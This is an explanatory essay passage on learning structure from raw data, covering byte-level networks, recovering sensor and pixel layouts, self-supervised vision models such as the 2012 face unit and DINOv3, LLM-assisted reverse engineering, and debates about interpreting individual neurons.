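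The network trained on MP3 bytes recognised 91.2% of spoken words, compared with 92.6% for a network that received a decoded spectrogram, a picture of how the sound's frequencies change over time. On a small collection of environmental sounds, it scored 59% and the spectrogram network scored 42%, with both trained from scratch. The bytes inside the MP3 frames stayed compressed, but someone who knew the standard had located the frames, which a learner with an unknown format would have to do itself. The training also used labels. JPEG has no marker between blocks, so Leon Alcazar and colleagues had to approximate the boundaries.

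Compression can even improve accuracy. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) describes networks that answer questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, with the picture and the question in one stream of bytes. JPEG bytes worked as well as pixel values, and on two kinds of question they raised accuracy by almost 7%. The researchers made these JPEGs from decoded images at a very low quality setting. They suggest that the encoder threw away fine detail and kept the shapes and colours the questions were about.

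Photographs of people are harder. *ByteAction* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to recognise forty human actions from JPEG bytes. It scored 62.0%, while five networks given decoded pixels scored between 81% and 88%. Four general-purpose byte models, including the kind that had answered questions about drawn scenes, scored 3% to 7%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Li and colleagues attribute these low scores to architecture. Previous training may matter as much, because their network started from a ByteFormer already trained on ImageNet's labels, and they describe no such start for the general-purpose models. They also resized every photograph and resaved it at quality 100, so the network did not read files as they occur on the internet.

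They were mainly interested in damaged files. In the mildest tests they altered or deleted about 12% of the bytes, after which standard decoders could open only about one file in a hundred. ByteAction, which had been trained on damaged files, still scored 59.3%, and a ByteFormer without that training scored 53.4%. A JPEG decoder has to follow the bits in sequence, and one wrong bit can make it misread those that follow. These networks lost so little accuracy that they were probably not decoding this way. The damage left about two thirds of the 128-byte stretches untouched, and the networks may have relied on patterns within such stretches. If so, a system can recognise from a file that someone is riding a horse without recovering the picture.

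Text is an easier test of learning from bytes, since in plain English text each letter is stored as one byte. Most language models receive text that a separate program, the tokenizer, has cut into words and parts of words. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, left the tokenizer out. They had a billion-parameter model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In its middle layers, the model drew information mainly from positions near the ends of the original words. They also made seven of its 28 layers work on averages of about four bytes instead of individual bytes. This barely affected its performance, but the same change badly hurt the performance of a model that used a tokenizer.

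So a network can find units somewhat like words in a stream of letters, though its training pushed it in that direction. During the first 30% of training it read and predicted bytes in groups of four, and it had extra vectors for short sequences of bytes. Wang and colleagues worked with the bytes of text, so their result does not show that similar units would appear in the Huffman-coded part of a picture.

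### Format knowledge from documents and programs

Commercial language models can explain a JPEG header because their training data include source code and technical documentation. From these they can learn what a quantisation table is without ever processing the bytes of a JPEG file. To test whether a model can also work out a format from the bytes alone, an experimenter needs a format that the training data do not describe.

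Such material is hard to find. Researchers often test AI systems on reverse-engineering puzzles, in which the solver receives a finished program and has to work out what it does. *Reveree* (2026) points out that many of these puzzles have detailed solutions online, so a model may succeed by recalling them.

Reading the documentation does not guarantee success either. *SEMPRE*, the work on network protocols, included a pilot study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had to mark where each field began and ended in 179 messages from four protocols. Its answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of true fields found with the share of proposed fields that were correct. A perfect score is 1. o3 scored 0.69 on Modbus, the simplest of the four, and below 0.50 on the others. All four are widely used, and two, FTP and DNS, are basic parts of the internet with public specifications. Newer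 models may well do better.

The full SEMPRE system, also built on o3, averaged 0.76 over a broader set of protocols, on which six older tools all scored below 0.40. SEMPRE also had access to the program that reads the messages, which it runs to track what happens to every byte. If the program always loads two bytes together and uses the result to determine how much more to read, those bytes are probably a length field. This method is practical for investigating an undocumented protocol, but it requires a working decoder.

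The same applies to a clearer case of a model inferring something it could not have recalled. Mirai is a malicious program that takes over internet-connected devices, and its source code is public. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) describes a test on a variant with a new encryption key, a new identifying number at the start of its messages and a completely rearranged list of attack codes. A language model that analysed the compiled program recovered all of these correctly. The new values could not have been in its training data, and it did not repeat the old attack codes. However, it had the program to work from, and the general design was familiar. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), a survey, lists a study of proprietary industrial protocols by Yang and colleagues in which the models received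 protocol knowledge from several sources along with the raw data.

AI agents' most visible success in reverse engineering has been with old video games. Hobbyists decompile these games, which means reconstructing the source code from the compiled version that the publisher sold. In October 2026 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of this work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator as saying that a moderately sized game used to take a team years. *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* (Tom's Hardware) reports that one developer's agents have rebuilt 83% of the functions in a 2009 Call of Duty game to match the original byte for byte.

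These projects start with a lot of existing work, tools and information. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* notes that many of them finish work that volunteers had already spent five or six years on, using mature tools for translating machine code. The administrator of decomp.dev also credited recent models with cross-referencing symbols and debug information, which can include names that the original programmers gave to parts of the code.

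The agents can also check every attempt by compiling their code with the original compiler and comparing the result with the published game. Any difference means that the function is not finished. TechSpot calls this answer key "the whole trick". Someone with an unknown data file has no such answer key without the program that writes or reads it.

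## Recovering the layout of an unknown sensor

Decoding a file produces a list of values, but a learner still has to find out which values belong next to each other. The lag method finds a picture's width because the values arrive row by row, so the pixel directly below another is always the same number of places later in the list. But a sensor's channels can arrive in any order. If someone shuffles a picture's pixels, no lag stands out, and a convolutional network also does badly because each of its small filters covers pixels from all over the scene.

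A single shuffled picture contains little information about the original layout. But many pictures shuffled in the same way, or a long recording from one sensor, often contain enough to recover it, because channels that are close together on the sensor tend to give similar readings.

### From differences to positions

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, compare two sensors by averaging the absolute difference between their readings:

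dᵢⱼ(t) = (1 / (t + 1)) Σ |xᵢ(τ) − xⱼ(τ)|

Here xᵢ(τ) is the reading of sensor i at time τ, and the sum runs over all times from 0 to t. The lag method does the same with two places in a file.

Take four invented light sensors:

| Time | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

A and C differ by 1 every time, so their average difference is 1. B and C differ by 3, 3, 0 and 4, which averages 2.5. The other averages are 1 for A and D, 1 for B and D, 2 for A and B, and 2 for C and D.

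We can treat these numbers as distances. If the sensors stand in a row in the order C, A, D, B, one unit apart, five of the six distances fit exactly. The distance between C and B should be 3 but came out as 2.5. At time 2 the light was brightest in the middle of the row, so the two ends gave the same reading. A program can spread this mismatch over several pairs by moving C and B inwards by an eighth of a unit each, which reduces the total squared error from 0.25 to 0.125.

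Finding positions that fit a table of distances is called embedding. An exact fit for n sensors can take as many as n − 1 dimensions, too many for a useful map. Pierce and Kuipers therefore used metric scaling, a standard technique that ranks dimensions by how much of the variation each accounts for. Their program keeps the dimensions before the largest drop in that amount, then adjusts the positions step by step to reduce the remaining error.

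### Sorting the inputs first

A real machine has several kinds of sensor, and a map that mixed them would mean little. Pierce and Kuipers tested their program on a simulated robot in a six-by-four-metre room. The robot had 29 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Twenty-four were range sensors, which measured the distance to the nearest object in 24 directions, up to one metre. One of these was broken and always gave 0.2. The other five inputs were a battery gauge and four compass elements, for east, north, west and south. The program had no description of any of the inputs. It gave the robot a new random motor command every second and collected 3,000 sets of readings in five minutes.

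To separate the kinds of sensor, the program used a second measure, which compares how often two inputs take each value. For instance, a compass element is always 0 or 1, while a range sensor gives many values in between. Each input had its own threshold, twice the distance to its nearest neighbour. The program counted two inputs as similar if the distance between them was within both inputs' thresholds on both measures.

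By this rule, the forward range sensor was similar only to the two on each side of it. Sensors on opposite sides of the robot face different parts of the room and often give different readings. The program therefore grouped inputs that were linked by a chain of similar ones, which put the 23 working range sensors in one group. The broken sensor, the battery gauge and each of the four compass elements was in a group of its own.

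Metric scaling found two main dimensions for the group, and the positions formed a ring with a gap where the broken sensor should have been. In another simulation, a patch of 25 light sensors moved over a photograph of the Oregon coast, and the same method recovered an approximate five-by-five grid.

The program recovered the ring without finding out that its sensors measured distance. It relied on the assumptions that readings change smoothly almost everywhere and that nothing moves unless the robot does. The second assumption matters mostly for later stages, in which the program learns what the motors do. The simulated sensors had no noise. Real sonar can break the smoothness assumption because of the way sound reflects off some surfaces. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, a later plan for work on physical robots, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues described the 1997 result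 as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem. They left open whether the method could cope with systematic sensor errors or tell apart two kinds of sensor that measure the same surroundings.

### How many pictures it takes

Pictures have far more channels than this robot had. The 729 pixels of a 27-by-27 picture can be ordered in 729! ways, a number with more than 1,700 digits. Some researchers had conjectured that the grid layout of images was a very strong prior that would take a huge number of bits to specify. In 2007, Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues tested in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* whether a program could instead learn the layout from a modest number of pictures.

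They shuffled the pixels in one fixed way and calculated the correlation ρ between every two pixels across the pictures. They then turned each correlation into a distance:

Dᵢⱼ = √(−log |ρᵢⱼ|)

A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.32, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 1.52. The formula uses the absolute value of the correlation because two pixels on either side of an edge can vary in opposite directions and still be close together.

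Such distances are reliable only between near neighbours, which sensors C and B above are not. Le Roux and colleagues got their best results with Isomap, a method that links each point to its nearest neighbours (they used four) and measures longer distances along the shortest chain of links. In the invented example, the chain from C through A and D to B has the correct length of 3.

About a thousand pictures of objects against cluttered backgrounds were enough to place 729 pixels to within roughly one pixel width. The typical error in a pixel's position was 9.25 pixel widths with 10 pictures, 1.68 with 100, 1.21 with 1,000 and 1.13 with 2,000.

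The huge number of possible pixel orders is no more of an obstacle than the number of possible file layouts was. Comparing 729 pixels in pairs gives 265,356 scores, and each is evidence about a small part of the map.

Le Roux and colleagues helped the program by telling it to use two dimensions, though the first two were dominant enough that a program could probably have inferred this. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they also removed pixels that hardly varied. The borders of these pictures are nearly always blank, so border pixels resemble each other even on opposite sides, which folds the map. The method also worked on spectrograms of blues recordings, where the two dimensions are time and pitch.

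The approach also works with real cameras. Grossmann, Gaspar and Orabona (2010), in *Discrete camera calibration from pixel streams*, recorded about five minutes of video with a hand-held camera that could see almost all the way round. The dissimilarity between two pixels' signals was closely related to the angle between the directions they pointed in. After measuring this relation with a calibrated camera, they could use it to estimate unknown angles. The estimates were rough but worked about equally well in different surroundings. Censi and Scaramuzza (2013), in *Calibration by correlation using metric embedding from non-metric similarities*, did not need to know the relation beforehand. They waved several kinds of camera around, including one with a fish-eye lens, and got results comparable to classical calibration.

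### Learning from shuffled pixels

A learner may not need exact positions. In *URLOST*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) only sorted pixels into groups before training a network on them. They used small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way. For each pair of pixels, they calculated the mutual information, which is how much knowing one value reduces the uncertainty about the other. They then grouped pixels with high mutual information into 64 clusters. These clusters are irregular versions of the square patches that vision networks usually receive.

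The network had to fill in hidden clusters from the visible ones, without labels. Because the pixels within each cluster were still in an arbitrary order, the network first applied a separate transformation to each cluster, which it learned during the same training.

A linear probe on the trained network correctly classified 86.4% of the shuffled pictures. With randomly chosen groups of pixels, accuracy was only 55.7%, so most of the gain came from grouping pixels that belonged together. Using one shared transformation for all clusters gave 80.7%. A convolutional network trained with a contrastive method scored 90.7% on normal pictures and 47.9% on shuffled ones. Because the two systems also differ in design and training, the gap between 90.7% and 86.4% does not isolate the effect of shuffling.

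Yun and colleagues also imitated the retina, which samples the centre of the scene densely and the edges sparsely. Their system scored 85.4% on these pictures, and the convolutional network scored 38.0%. The main practical limit is the number of pairs. Their implementation becomes too slow above roughly 10,000 channels, and a one-megapixel colour photograph has three million.

### Shifts instead of distances

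All these methods assume that each channel records one spot. If each channel instead mixes light from many spots, similar channels no longer have to be neighbours. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (Efe and Ozakin, 2026) uses a different regularity, which can persist despite such mixing. A scene shifted slightly to the left is about as likely as the original, so a shift leaves the overall statistics of a collection of pictures unchanged. In shuffled data, a shift moves values between channels in a particular way, which their program searches for.

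In simplified form, the program calculates

y(t) = w · R(−t) x

where x is the list of input values, R(t) is the learned rule for a shift by t, and w is a learned filter that picks out one spot. For a picture, t has two parts, one for each direction. Applying a grid of shifts and reading the same spot after each one produces a complete picture y.

Training rewards three properties of the output y. Its statistics should stay the same when the picture moves by one step. Values at different places should share as little information as possible, which discourages blurring. The picture as a whole should keep as much variety as possible, because a blank output would otherwise satisfy the other two requirements. On one kind of artificial waveform, the recovered signal had a correlation of 0.981 with the true one, but only 0.012 without the requirement of unchanged statistics.

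Efe and Ozakin then tried shuffled MNIST digits. The correlation between the recovered and original pictures was 0.995 for pictures of 15 by 15 pixels and 0.947 for 27 by 27. On the same data, Le Roux and colleagues' approach with Isomap reached 0.763 and 0.611, and a version using UMAP, a newer embedding method, reached 0.790 and 0.702. Efe and Ozakin's method takes much more computation. It used 500,000 training pictures and took 41 hours for the smaller size and 132 for the larger. The pictures also suited the method, since the researchers had added blank margins to the digits and cropped them at random so that a digit could appear anywhere.

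In a harder test, they split every pixel into its eight bits and shuffled all the bits together. The smaller pictures became 1,800 unlabelled zeros and ones, and the larger ones 5,832. The correlations were still 0.944 and 0.941. The program had learned which bits belonged to the same pixel and how much each contributed to its brightness. This partly answers the LessWrong argument about how anyone could tell where one value ends and the next begins, because the program grouped the bits correctly even though they were out of sequence. However, it did receive the number of pixels in the picture.

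The recovered layout can reflect what the sensors respond to rather than where they are. Efe and Ozakin also used recordings from 110 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse watching striped patterns at six angles. Their program arranged the recordings around a circle that matched the angle of the stripes, with a correlation of 0.851.

### What stays ambiguous

In the invented example, the order B, D, A, C fits the distances as well as C, A, D, B. Reflection and rotation leave every distance unchanged, so a method that uses only distances cannot determine which version is right, however much data it has. Efe and Ozakin's method has a similar limit, because mirrored pictures have shifts too. Both groups had to use the original layout to score their results. Le Roux and colleagues first rotated, scaled and mirrored each recovered map to get the best match, while Efe and Ozakin took the best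 of the eight possible combinations of flips and exchanged axes.

The scale of a flat layout also can't be recovered if the relation between similarity and distance is unknown. Censi and Scaramuzza prove that it can be recovered for pixels that point in different directions from one centre, because those directions lie on a sphere. A large triangle on a sphere has wider angles than a small one, so the shape of the layout determines its scale.

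A learner can still form categories from pictures that are all mirrored in the same way, since a mirrored cat keeps its ears and whiskers. The ambiguity matters when the learner has to connect its map with something outside it, such as the word "left". Knowing the true positions of three pixels not in a straight line would settle a flat map's orientation, reflection and scale.

### When the map comes out wrong

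Sensors can give similar readings without being close together. Pierce and Kuipers put their robot in a room six metres long and half a metre wide. Opposite range sensors often gave similar readings, because both faced a nearby wall or both faced down the length of the room. The program still placed adjacent sensors close together, but it needed four dimensions to fit the distances it had inferred from the readings, and it no longer found a ring. In three dimensions, the sensors lay along a curve like the stitching on a baseball. The inferred distances depended partly on the shape of the room, so more driving in the same room would not have corrected them.

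A camera always held level could also produce a stretched map, because real scenes have different statistics horizontally and vertically. Grossmann and colleagues avoided this problem by turning their camera in all directions.

When channels are independent, there is no layout to find. If four sensors give unrelated random readings with the same spread, every pair is about equally far apart. Four points at exactly equal distances must be the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which takes three dimensions, and each further sensor adds another. Grossmann and colleagues used the normalised information distance, which equals 1 when two channels are independent, so a table of pairwise distances filled with ones is a clear sign of this case.

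The methods also fail if the pixel order changes with every picture. Channel A might then hold a corner pixel in one picture and a central pixel in the next, and over many pictures every pair of channels becomes equally similar. Only properties that do not depend on order remain, such as the number of dark pixels. The compressed part of JPEG files presents a similar problem. The thousandth byte describes a different part of the picture in each file, so comparing byte positions across files reveals little about which parts of the scene are neighbours.

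## How faces and other categories emerge from unlabelled images

Once a learner has the pixels in the right places, it can look for patterns that cover larger areas, such as faces. A network trained to predict missing parts of pictures doesn't have to be told to look for faces, because finding them is one way to lower its error.

### Why prediction favours categories

Suppose a network sees half of a picture and has to predict whether a certain spot in the other half is dark. In pictures of faces the spot usually falls on an eye and is dark 90% of the time. In other pictures it is dark 10% of the time. If half the pictures show faces and the network can't tell which, its best choice is to give "dark" a probability of one half, and its average penalty is 1 bit. If it can tell, the average penalty falls to

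−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

A feature that separates faces from other things therefore saves 0.53 bits on this one spot. It also saves bits on the mouth, the hairline and the neck.

The saving depends on how common faces are. If only 3% of the pictures show them, a network that doesn't use the category has an average penalty of just 0.54 bits, because the spot is nearly always light. Recognising faces then saves only 0.07 bits. Simpler regularities, such as the similar brightness of neighbouring pixels, save much more, and a small network may have no capacity left for anything else. The argument also isn't specific to the categories that people use. "Pictures taken at dusk" may help with prediction as much as "faces" does.

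### Three training objectives

Next-pixel prediction treats a picture as a row of values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, usually read from the top left to the bottom right. The probability of the whole picture is a product:

Pr(x) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability that the network gives to the true value of a pixel after receiving all the earlier ones. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this product, which equals the sum of the penalties for the individual pixels:

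L = −Σᵢ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In masked prediction, a program hides a random part of each picture and the network predicts it from the rest. Only the hidden part counts towards the penalty. Masked autoencoders (MAE) hide square patches and predict their pixels, while other methods predict an internal representation of the missing patch. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which predicting representations produced higher-level features than predicting pixels. This is probably because the network no longer has to get every hair and blade of grass right.

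Self-distillation, the method behind the DINO family of vision networks, uses two copies of a network, called the student and the teacher. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, describe the usual procedure. A program cuts two large crops and eight small ones from a picture and randomly changes their colours. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all ten. For each crop, a network outputs a list of probabilities over many categories, which have no names and no meaning set in advance. The penalty compares the outputs for two different crops:

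−Σₖ Tₖ log Sₖ

Here Tₖ is the teacher's probability for category k on one crop, and Sₖ is the student's on another. Training adjusts the student to lower this penalty. The teacher's parameters then move a small step towards the student's, so the teacher is a running average of recent versions of the student.

One crop might show a forehead and eyes, and another a mouth and chin. The student can match the teacher's output if both networks respond to what the crops have in common, which is that they come from a face. The outputs could also match if both networks gave the same output for every picture, so DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs to keep any single category from dominating. DINOv2, the next version, adds a form of masked prediction, in which some patches are hidden from the student and its features there are trained to match those of the teacher, which receives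 the patches intact.

### The face unit of 2012

Researchers at Google and Stanford ran the best-known early test of whether categories emerge without labels. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011; presented at a conference in 2012) used one random 200-by-200-pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. An ordinary face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of the patches the researchers sampled from these frames.

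Their network was an autoencoder, which learns to rebuild its input from internal numbers. A second part of the penalty encouraged similar units to work in groups, so that a group's output would change little when the picture shifted slightly. The network had nine layers and a billion parameters, and training took three days on 1,000 computers. Each unit received input from only a small region of the layer below, so the picture's two-dimensional layout was built into the network. Unlike a convolutional network, it did not use the same filters at every position.

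The trained network had no unit marked as a face detector, so Le and colleagues used labels to look for one. They collected 37,000 test pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For every unit, they tried 20 thresholds and recorded how accurately the best threshold separated faces from other pictures. They then reported the unit with the highest accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
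| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit after training without the frames in which a detector found faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters cut from the training pictures | 74.0% |
| Best unit after normal training | 81.7% |

The best unit made about half as many errors as always answering "no face". Choosing the unit and threshold on the same pictures used for scoring inflates any network's score, but the untrained network had the same advantage and reached only 67.0%. The test faces also came from a different collection than the other pictures, so a unit could gain some accuracy by responding to the framing or picture quality. The control network trained without faces took the same test and scored about nine percentage points lower, so that much of the accuracy depended on having faces in the training frames.

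The unit kept responding when the researchers enlarged, shifted or turned a face, though they tested each change on only ten faces. They used the same method to find weaker units for human bodies (76.7%) and cat faces (74.8%).

Le and colleagues then trained the network with labels to sort ImageNet pictures into about 22,000 categories. It scored 15.8%, against 9.3% for the best earlier system. Without training on unlabelled pictures first, the same network scored 13.6%, so the unlabelled pictures accounted for 2.2 points of the 6.5-point improvement.

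### Predicting pictures one pixel at a time

In 2020, Chen, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language-model network on pictures and called it Image GPT (*Generative Pretraining from Pixels*). They shrank each picture to between 32 and 64 pixels a side and gave every pixel one of 512 colours. The smallest pictures became rows of 1,024 numbers, and the network received no information about which pixels were above or below each other.

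They also trained a version with masked prediction, hiding 15% of the pixels at random. This version learned a separate vector for each position and had no other information about position. It could have learned just as much if the pixels of every picture had been shuffled in the same way. Such a network has to learn the pixel layout that Le Roux and colleagues recovered from correlations.

A linear probe on the next-pixel version correctly classified 60.3% of ImageNet pictures at 32 by 32 pixels. A larger network with 6.8 billion parameters reached 72.0% on 64-by-64 pictures. SimCLR, a contrastive method that used full-size pictures, scored 76.5% with about an eighteenth of the larger network's parameters.

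In Image GPT, probe accuracy rose until about the middle of the network and then fell, whereas networks trained with labels usually give the best probe results near the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers gather information about the whole picture and the later ones use it to predict the next pixel. Networks that predicted pixels better also had higher probe accuracy, both over the course of training and across networks of different sizes. We would expect this if categories help with prediction, but a correlation can't show that the networks used them for it.

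In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how much further next-pixel prediction could go. Quoc Le, who led the 2012 experiment, co-wrote the paper, which first appeared in November 2025. The team trained its networks on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million varied images, without using the labels. The networks received each pixel with its position in a single row, as Image GPT had.

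With a fixed amount of computation, one can train a large network on few pictures or a small network on many. Yan and colleagues trained 35 networks at each of three picture sizes to find the best balance. For classification at 32 by 32 pixels, they found

N ∝ C^0.56 and D ∝ C^0.44

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training pixels. With ten times the computation, the best network is about 3.6 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many pixels.

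The researchers tested the rule by training a network with 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations, five times their previous maximum. The rule predicted a probe accuracy of 46.39% on ImageNet, and the network scored 46.41%. Within this range, the amount of category information in the representation grows predictably with training compute, although the training objective does not involve categories.

Pixels are an inefficient source of knowledge about categories. The best balance between training data and model size required over 400 pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for text. Yan and colleagues explain that the word "cat" already stands for something with fur and whiskers, whereas a single pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky.

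They project that 10²⁴ operations would bring accuracy to 79.0% for 32-by-32 pictures and 84.9% for 64-by-64 ones. The larger pictures would need a network of 81 billion parameters and half a billion images. They consider enough images already available, so they regard computation as the main obstacle, and they expect the approach to become feasible within five years. By their figures, MAE achieved comparable results with 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations and DINO with 2.1 × 10²⁰. Next-pixel prediction would therefore need roughly 2,000 times as much computation as MAE and almost 5,000 times as much as DINO.

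The projection extends to nearly 3,000 times the computation used in the largest run. At 64 by 64 pixels, projected accuracy rises by about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computation, which would take it past 100% before 10²⁶ operations. The trend must therefore flatten at some point, but the tested range doesn't show where.

Yan and colleagues also had the networks complete pictures from the top half. Increasing the image size from 32 to 64 pixels a side clearly improved the completions but barely improved classification. A very small version of a picture apparently contains much of the information about what it shows, while a convincing completion also requires the right textures.

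### DINOv3 and its successors

DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, combines self-distillation with masked prediction in a network of 6.7 billion parameters. In a shortened trial run, a linear probe on its representation scored 87.2% on ImageNet. Siméoni and colleagues also froze the full network and used labels to train other components to find objects and their outlines from its features. The resulting systems scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of locating objects, and 63.0 on ADE20k, which measures how well predicted regions overlap with the true ones. Both scores beat those of specialised systems.

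As training continued, the network kept getting better at classifying whole pictures, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at showing which parts of a picture belonged to which object. The features of a patch on one object became similar to those of unrelated patches elsewhere. A network can therefore get better at recognising that a picture contains a face while getting worse at locating the face.

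Siméoni and colleagues corrected this with a method called Gram anchoring. It compares the patches of each picture with one another and penalises the network if their similarities drift away from those in an earlier version of itself:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S holds the current features of one patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds the same for the earlier version. Multiplying either table by its transpose gives the similarity of every pair of patches, and the double bars stand for the sum of squared differences. The features can still change, as long as patches that were similar stay similar. Performance on outlines recovered noticeably within 10,000 steps.

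*CODI* (October 2026) reports a training method that, for small networks, scored 1.2 points higher than Gram anchoring on region overlap when both started from a trained DINOv2 network. Training with the new method from the beginning raised the advantage to 2.9 points.

### Help hidden in the pictures

None of these networks needed labels for its main training, but each had other help.

| Experiment | Picture layout | Changes to the pictures | Source of the pictures |
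|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Built in | Resized | Random YouTube frames |
| Chen and colleagues | One row of pixels | Shrunk, fewer colours, some crops | ImageNet, plus web images chosen to resemble it |
| Yan and colleagues | One row of pixels | Shrunk, cropped, sometimes mirrored | 300 million varied images |
| Siméoni and colleagues | Built in | Ten crops per picture | Selected Instagram posts, ImageNet and other collections |

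All four also started from decoded pixels, and people had taken the photographs or filmed the videos.

Crops and mirror images matter much more in some methods than in others. Image GPT trained its largest network on web images without random crops or mirroring. Yan and colleagues cropped and mirrored their pictures, but this only gave the network more varied pictures to predict. In self-distillation, the crops are part of the task, because training penalises different outputs for two crops of the same picture.

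Sunagad and colleagues removed parts of this procedure one at a time and trained each version on ImageNet without labels, except where noted. They tested classification and also whether a network's features could match points on different objects of the same kind, such as the left ears of two cats.

| Training | Points matched correctly |
|---|---|
| DINOv2: large and small crops, with masked patches | 42.5% |
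| DINO: large and small crops | 32.0% |
| Two large crops only | 31.2% |
| The same crop twice, with different colours | 20.1% |
| One large crop and eight small ones | 10.6% |
| Crops from two pictures with the same ImageNet label | 7.3% |
| Masked patches only | 6.8% |

Two large crops from different parts of the same picture were enough for most of the effect. Leaving out the small crops hardly changed the matching score, though it lowered probe accuracy on ImageNet from 79.3% to 72.6%. Pairing different pictures of the same category gave the network more human knowledge than the normal procedure does, but the matching score collapsed. Corresponding parts of such pictures, such as the ears of two cats in different poses, are in unrelated places.

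Masked prediction failed on its own here, but this isn't evidence against MAE, which trains the network to reproduce real pixels. This version trains the network to match its teacher's features instead, so the network learns nothing if those features carry no information.

Self-distillation also benefits from the centred objects that Lao described in web images, because two large crops of such an image usually show the same thing. In a street scene, one crop might contain a bus and the other a shop window, and the penalty would still push the network to treat them alike. Sunagad and colleagues trained only on ImageNet, so their results don't show how well two crops would work on images without centred objects.

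Meta also selected the images, starting with about 17 billion from public Instagram posts. For the main part of the training set, a program used DINOv2's features to sort them into groups and chose 1.7 billion that covered the groups evenly. Another part consisted of images similar to those in existing research collections. In a comparison using short training runs, common categories emerged even without this selection, with a probe accuracy on ImageNet of 84.8% for unselected images and 87.2% for selected ones. Selection helped much more with fine distinctions, raising accuracy at identifying plant and animal species from 70.1% to 87.0%.

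Image GPT may have gained even more from its choice of training pictures. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter for every pixel, training the version that scored 60.3% took about 10²¹ operations. Yan and colleagues project that their method would need ten times as many to reach the same score at the same picture size. The two projects differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Image GPT trained on ImageNet, which also supplied its test, while Yan and colleagues used a broader collection.

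Even unselected Instagram posts are pictures that someone decided to take and share. The random video frames of 2012 were less carefully composed, and faces appeared in them at many sizes and positions, but somebody had still chosen what to film. Footage from cameras worn by small children involves less of this choice. Yun and colleagues showed with their shuffled photographs that a network can recover the layout of the pixels from the data and then learn useful categories. None of the experiments in this section removed the decoder.

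### What a face neuron shows

The 2012 result suggested that researchers could understand a network by finding out what each of its neurons responds to. Later findings made this look much harder. In a well-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image network trained with labels, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron to represent unrelated things.

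In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata had helped introduce the explanation while working at OpenAI. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share.

If so, a test with cats but no cars would have made a shape detector look like a cat detector. The face unit could also be a shape detector. Le and colleagues tested it on faces and randomly chosen objects, few of which look like a face, so a unit that responded to any oval with two dark spots might also have scored well. The unit's response to turned heads is some evidence against this. A stronger test would include objects that resemble faces, such as electrical sockets, and faces without the usual arrangement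 of features.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with more recent design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new one. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. A network's size may therefore affect whether it has one neuron for faces in general or several for different sorts of face.

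Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the number depends on what counts as one job. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by Cammarata's group, found that most neurons in another language model had a single dominant function, but that some did have unrelated functions.

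All these descriptions depend partly on what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked instead at what each neuron adds to a language model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). They describe a neuron that is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely (the program is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

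Shone and Dunlap checked their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Le and colleagues reported no such test of the face unit. They showed that it responded to faces, which makes it a feature, but not that the network used it to rebuild pictures. Switching the unit off could test this. If the network then rebuilt faces less well but other objects as well as before, the case for calling the unit a concept would be stronger.

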